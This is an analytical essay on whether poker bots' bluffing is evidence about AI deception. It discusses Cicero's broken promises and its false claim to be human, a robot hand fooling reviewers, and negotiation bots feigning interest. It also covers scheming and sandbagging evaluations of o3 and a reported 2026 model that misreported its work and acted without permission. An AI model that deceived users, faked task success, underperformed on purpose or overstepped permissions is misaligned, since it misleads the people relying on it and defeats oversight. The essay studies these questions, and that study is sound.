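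He also told Fridman that AI would make the world "much safer", and he gave Konnikova some of his reasons. Mind Matters' *Does AI Really Get Poker?* (2020) quotes him as saying that AI removes irrationality and emotion from decisions and can "lift non-experts to the level of experts", so that naive negotiators have "a better weapon". Mind Matters replied with one word, "China". The objection is partly fair, because a tool that helps a weak negotiator also helps a hostile government. If both sides have equally good tools, neither gains an advantage when one side's gain is the other's loss. The world becomes safer only if the tools help both sides avoid mistakes that would hurt them both.

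Sandholm's two main fears for humanity were climate change and nuclear war. His fear of climate change goes back to his childhood in Helsinki, where the cod disappeared one summer when he was about ten, according to Pittsburgh Magazine's *Chasing Rabbits*. Two of his companies commissioned studies of what they could do about the climate, including better markets for pollution credits. He concluded that such markets had failed mostly because of a lack of political will, which better market design would not fix.

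Sandholm said the danger of nuclear war was perhaps greater than ever. The traditional argument for deterrence needs only a small table of outcomes, in which any attack destroys both sides, so neither gains by attacking first. He thinks this works for a few superpowers but is now too simple. Smaller weapons make it easier to start a nuclear exchange, and small countries or non-state groups might obtain them.

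His company Strategy Robot, a Pentagon contractor, now works on this problem among others. He told CBS News' *Can AI be trusted in warfare?* that it aims to give the United States and its allies "a superior AI capability". According to the Coconote notes, the company works on fighter tactics, drone swarms and models of how a nuclear crisis might escalate or calm down. The notes also record that it makes planning software, not autonomous weapons, and follows existing Defense Department policies.

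The strong guarantee behind Libratus does not apply in a nuclear crisis. It depends on a two-player zero-sum game, and Sandholm told Fridman that the reasoning "falls apart" even with two players if the game is not zero-sum. A nuclear crisis is not zero-sum, because both sides can lose. Software might still help planners find risks they had overlooked, but planners could not rely on it for a strategy that is safe whatever the other side does.

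### His views since 2018

He was still optimistic in August 2024, when Pittsburgh Quarterly ran a profile of him titled *AI's Benefits Far Outweigh its Dangers*. In it, Buteau quotes him as saying that "AI can make better decisions than humans" and that this will improve the world.

By November 2025 he was also talking about language models. According to the Coconote notes, he considers them useful but less reliable for strategy than programs that reason about the structure of a game. He worried about the models making false statements, disruption to skilled professions and people losing their own abilities through overuse. He had seen students do well on homework with AI tools but worse in exams.

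Sandholm does not appear to have spoken publicly about AI deception as a separate risk. He and Brown came closest in the Reddit session, when a user asked whether programs posing as human players would end online poker. People who join such a game expect human opponents, so a hidden program misleads them in a way that a bluff does not.

They answered that poker sites only have to catch enough programs to make cheating unprofitable, since a site confiscates all the money in a program's account when it catches one. For example, if a program won $1,000 a month and stood to lose $9,000 when caught, a 10% chance of detection each month would reduce the expected profit to zero.

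## Whether poker bluffing is evidence about AI that misleads people

People at first welcomed Libratus's bluffing. In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the win in January 2017, Frank Pfenning, then head of its computer science department, called it "a tremendous step forward scientifically". He imagined a smartphone that could negotiate the price of a new car for its owner. Quartz suggested that the program could be useful "in a board room, or a war room", for example by working out when a foreign power was bluffing about its military strength.

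When Pluribus appeared in 2019, some reporters used harsher words. Hernandez's article in the Wall Street Journal called the program's skill deception, and The Decoder's *Why Facebook's poker AI is a big step for artificial intelligence* said the program had learned "to lie itself". Robophilosophy's *Deceptive Machines* pointed out that bluffing need not count as cheating.

*AI Deception*, a survey by Park and colleagues (2023) that the journal Patterns published in May 2024, made Pluribus a standard example of AI deception. El País began its story, *Why it is so dangerous for AI to learn how to lie*, with a poker player who makes the biggest bet on bad cards, then revealed that the player was an AI. The Guardian, as quoted by MIT News, listed bluffing alongside "double-crossing opponents" and "pretending to be human". A story on Nordot called the poker programs "chatbots", although Pluribus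 cannot generate text.

The survey has only a short passage on Pluribus. Park and colleagues write that poker gives players many chances to misrepresent their strength, and they describe a video in which the program made a large bet without the best cards and scared the other players into folding. They add that this ability helped Pluribus become the first superhuman program at "heads-up" (two-player) hold'em, which is a mistake, because Pluribus played six-player poker. They give far more space to Cicero, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy, and call it "an expert liar".

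Treating poker as a warning about AI in general takes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The programs came to bluff without anyone telling them to.
2. Bluffing is deception.
3. Systems that optimise a goal will find deception wherever it pays.
4. So AI systems that deal with people will mislead them unless someone prevents it.

The first premise is true, though people somewhat influenced how often Pluribus bluffed. Darren Elias found that an early version bluffed too much, according to a New York Times article reprinted by Portside. The researchers modified and retrained the program after he and other players made suggestions. The other two premises are less certain.

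### Whether a bluff is deception

Park and colleagues define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" to achieve something other than saying what is true. Pluribus's goal was to win chips, so it certainly meets the second part of this definition. It is harder to say whether Pluribus systematically caused false beliefs.

In the small betting game described earlier, a single bluff moves an opponent who knows the bettor's strategy away from the truth, because the probability they give to a losing hand falls from one half to one third. Yet such an opponent's beliefs are accurate on average, and the bettor's actions as a whole are informative:

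| What the bettor does | Hands in 100 | Probability the opponent gives to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Bets a winning hand | 50 | 2/3 |
| Bluffs with a losing hand | 25 | 1/3 |
| Checks a losing hand | 25 | 1 |

The average in the last column, weighted by the number of hands, is two thirds. Before the bettor acted it was one half, so the opponent ends up better informed despite the bluffs. A bettor who never bluffed would reveal every hand, raising the average to 1. Bluffing in this game therefore mostly hides information.

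That calculation assumes the opponent knows the strategy, but the professionals had to estimate how often Pluribus bluffed. A player who thought one bet in ten was a bluff, when it was really one in three, would regularly hold false beliefs and fold too often. Pluribus would profit from the mistake without having set out to cause it. In Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, Noam Brown said the program kept to a "fixed strategy" whatever its opponents did.

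Park and colleagues also offer a simpler test, which is whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human. Most people would say a human bluffer deceives the other players, so Pluribus's bluffing is deceptive by this test. But they would not call the bluffer a liar. In an appendix, Park and colleagues give the traditional definition of lying as saying something you believe is false so that the listener will believe it. A player who bets makes no claim about their cards, and everyone at the table knows that players bet on weak hands.

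Michael Rovatsos, a professor of AI at the University of Edinburgh, made a similar point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving*. He said that human players know others might deceive them in these games and should expect the same from an AI. The professionals who faced Pluribus knew which player was the program and had agreed to a game in which bluffing is normal. Because they had consented, its bluffs wronged nobody, though they were no less misleading.

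Brown defended the program, *Pluribus*, differently. "When the bot 'bluffs', it doesn't view it as deceptive or dishonest," he told BBC News, "it's just the way to make the most money." He was right that the program had no concept of honesty. But this is a weak defence, because the effect on people does not depend on whether a program has such a concept. Victims of a program that sent misleading invoices would lose money even if it had no concept of honesty.

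This is why Park and colleagues' definition does not require a system to have beliefs or intentions. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds told the Science Media Centre that, given this definition, Park and colleagues argue convincingly that AI systems can behave deceptively. Daniel Chavez Heras of King's College London objected that the definition leaves out the people who choose a system's goals. Both can be right, because the definition identifies behaviour that can harm people, and those who set the goal may still be responsible for that behaviour.

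Bluffing is deception in a broad sense, but the argument's conclusion is about misleading people who have not agreed to it, and poker provides no examples of that.

### Cicero's promises

Cicero is a harder case because it made promises in words. It played Diplomacy, in which seven players each control a country on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. The rules allow players to break their word, but nobody can get far without allies.

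Meta said it had trained Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. Meta used a "truthful" subset of its data and trained the program to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. Park and colleagues read transcripts of Cicero's games and found many broken promises.

In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved into the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. One of Cicero's developers had said that its messages always matched its current plans. If so, Cicero would break a promise only when its plans had changed. A change of plans cannot explain this case, because Cicero had planned the attack before it made the promise to England.

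Diplomacy players expect betrayal, as Rovatsos noted, so they have consented to much of this. Their consent does not obviously cover another of Park and colleagues' examples. After Cicero went offline for ten minutes, a human player asked where it had been, and it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. A player who accepts false promises about fleets has not necessarily agreed to be misled about whether an opponent is human. Rovatsos thinks the law should require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

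Cicero's lies are better evidence about AI systems that talk to people than Pluribus's bluffs are. Cicero made false statements in ordinary language, even though its developers had tried to prevent them. But it made them in a game where lying is an accepted tactic.

### Whether business works like poker

Pfenning's car-buying phone would bluff outside games. In the 1968 Harvard Business Review essay *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, Albert Carr argued that business works like poker, and that both have their own ethics, which differ from those of private life. In his view, a businessperson who bluffs within the law is no more dishonest than a poker player, because everyone involved knows not to expect the whole truth. Carr applied this to dealings with customers, unions and government officials as well as with rival firms.

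If Carr was right, people who do business with an AI negotiator have consented to its bluffs by taking part. Daryl Koehn replied in *Business and Game-Playing* (1997) that the analogy between business and games is too weak to support Carr's conclusion. Poker players consent more clearly than many people in business do, because they choose to sit down, know the rules and can lose only the chips in front of them. Many people have to buy insurance or find a job, and they may not know what the other side considers fair.

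Thomas Carson proposed a more precise rule in *Second Thoughts about Bluffing* (1993). He argued that negotiators may misstate their position if they have good reason to think the other side is doing the same, but that doing so is usually wrong otherwise. On this view, a buyer's phone could tell a car dealer that its owner's limit was $20,000 when it was really $22,000, as long as it had good reason to think the dealer was also exaggerating. It should not say this to a private seller who had just named the lowest price they could accept.

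An AI system that served millions of customers would deal with many people who take its statements at face value. A Bloomberg column about Solly, the program that bluffs at Liar's Poker, suggested that people may soon need such skills, or an AI of their own, to deal with Amazon, government agencies and medical insurers. But a patient who asks an insurer whether it will pay for an operation expects a true answer. If the insurer's program gave a false answer because it would lead many patients to drop their claims, Carr's comparison with poker would not excuse the deception.

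### Whether deception pays outside poker

Explaining the third premise, Park told Courthouse News that deception arises when it is the most effective way for a system to do the task it is being trained on. This is a modest claim about what has happened in training. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), makes the stronger claim that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when outside conditions trigger it.

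Poker supports the modest claim, but it is a game in which deception was always likely to help. In a zero-sum game, anything a player reveals that helps the opponent must hurt the player, so players gain nothing by being trustworthy. Sandholm told Popular Science that many real-world applications "are not two-player zero-sum games". In most dealings, both sides can gain from an agreement, and they often meet again.

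Repeated dealings reward honesty only when people are likely to discover deception. Suppose a shop makes $10 from each honest sale and $30 from a misleading one, and an honestly treated customer has an 80% chance of returning after each purchase. That customer is worth $50 to the shop on average. If misled customers always notice and never return, each is worth only $30, so a program that maximises profit should be honest. But if they notice only a quarter of the time, their chance of returning falls only to 60%, and misleading a customer every time earns $75 on average.

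Rules can also change the result. A fine of $30 for each misleading sale that a customer noticed would cut the shop's expected profit from deception from $75 to $56.25, and a fine of $60 would cut it to $37.50, less than the shop could earn honestly. Making deception less profitable than honesty, which is the aim of mechanism design, can therefore be enough to prevent it. Rovatsos went too far when he told the Science Media Centre that designers can avoid deception only by removing it as an option.

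Some lies hurt the liar even in Diplomacy. El País reported that Meta's staff had noticed Cicero making worse moves when it lied, which was one reason they tried to make it more honest. Human players also lie less than the game's reputation suggests. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used records of twelve games in which the players had marked their own lies. Only 842 of 17,289 messages, about 5%, contained one.

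Wongkamjan and colleagues used the payoffs in Diplomacy to spot deceptive offers. In their example, Austria asks Italy to support its army in Serbia but could use the help to attack Trieste. The method uses Cicero's estimates of how good each position is to make three comparisons. "Bait" is how much Italy would gain by agreeing if Austria kept its word. "Switch" is how much worse off Italy would be if it agreed and Austria betrayed it. "Edge" is how much Austria would gain from Italy's agreement if Austria was planning the betrayal. All three are positive here, so the offer looks attractive to Italy, harmful to Italy if Austria is lying, and profitable for Austria.

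A classifier combines these numbers with the wording of the message. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 messages, of which 80 were lies. It was more accurate than a language model they had trained for the same task. Another language model, which judged the messages directly, flagged many truthful ones as lies. The test shows that players can use the same calculations to detect lies as to decide when lying would benefit them. It doesn't show how well the method would catch an AI, because the lies came from people.

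Park and colleagues' survey contains better evidence than poker for the third premise. In 2017, a Meta team trained a program to negotiate with people over how to divide a set of items. It learned to feign interest in items it did not want so that it could later "concede" them in exchange for ones it did. Deception helped the program even though such a negotiation, unlike poker, can leave both sides better off.

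In another experiment, OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by rewarding it whenever a human reviewer approved. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to have grasped the ball. Unlike poker players, the reviewers had not agreed to a game of deception. They wanted to know whether the hand had done the task, and the training rewarded a false impression. Park and colleagues note that this happened even though the system was not explicitly aware of the reviewer.

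### Evidence from language models

Unlike Pluribus, language models first learn to predict text, much of it written by people, and developers then train them further with human feedback and with tasks whose results can be checked. Neither stage computes an equilibrium. Cohn thought it unsurprising that such models deceive, because the text they learn from includes plays and books whose plots depend on deception. Training on human approval may be a second cause, because it can reward a model for appearing to have done well, as it did with the robot hand.

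Tests for deception in these models cover more than strategic lying. *Contrastive representation learning for self-supervised deception detection in edge LLMs*, a 2026 paper, describes DeceptionBench, a benchmark whose 180 scenarios include telling users what they want to hear, avoiding honest answers and deliberately doing badly on a test. Poker has no equivalent of flattering a user, so a result about bluffing could not predict how often a model flatters users.

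A test for lying also has to separate lies from mistakes. Ren and colleagues did this in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) by first asking a model neutral questions to find out what it treated as true. They then gave it a reason to say something else, for example by having it act as a publicist for a company with something to hide. They counted an answer as a lie only if it contradicted the model's earlier answers. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Because the prompts pushed the models towards lying, the results show how they respond to pressure but not how often they lie to ordinary users.

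In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. They ran 26 evaluations containing more than 180 simulated situations. OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly in 13% of cases. After OpenAI trained it to reason about written principles against deception before acting, the rate fell to 0.4%.

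The true improvement may be smaller than measured, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that someone might be testing them, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Even so, the experiment shows that training can change how often a model deceives.

The original o3 sometimes hid its actions in these tests, but it was one of the models that rarely bluffed when they lost to Solly at Liar's Poker, a game that rewards bluffing. This counts against the idea that capable systems discover deception wherever it is useful. It also means that a model's play in a bluffing game is a poor guide to whether it will be honest with its users.

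In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns that included deception. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than the company's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

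A user who asks an AI system to do a job and reads its report on the work has not agreed to a contest. If the system reports a test that it did not run, the user may rely on software that nobody has checked.
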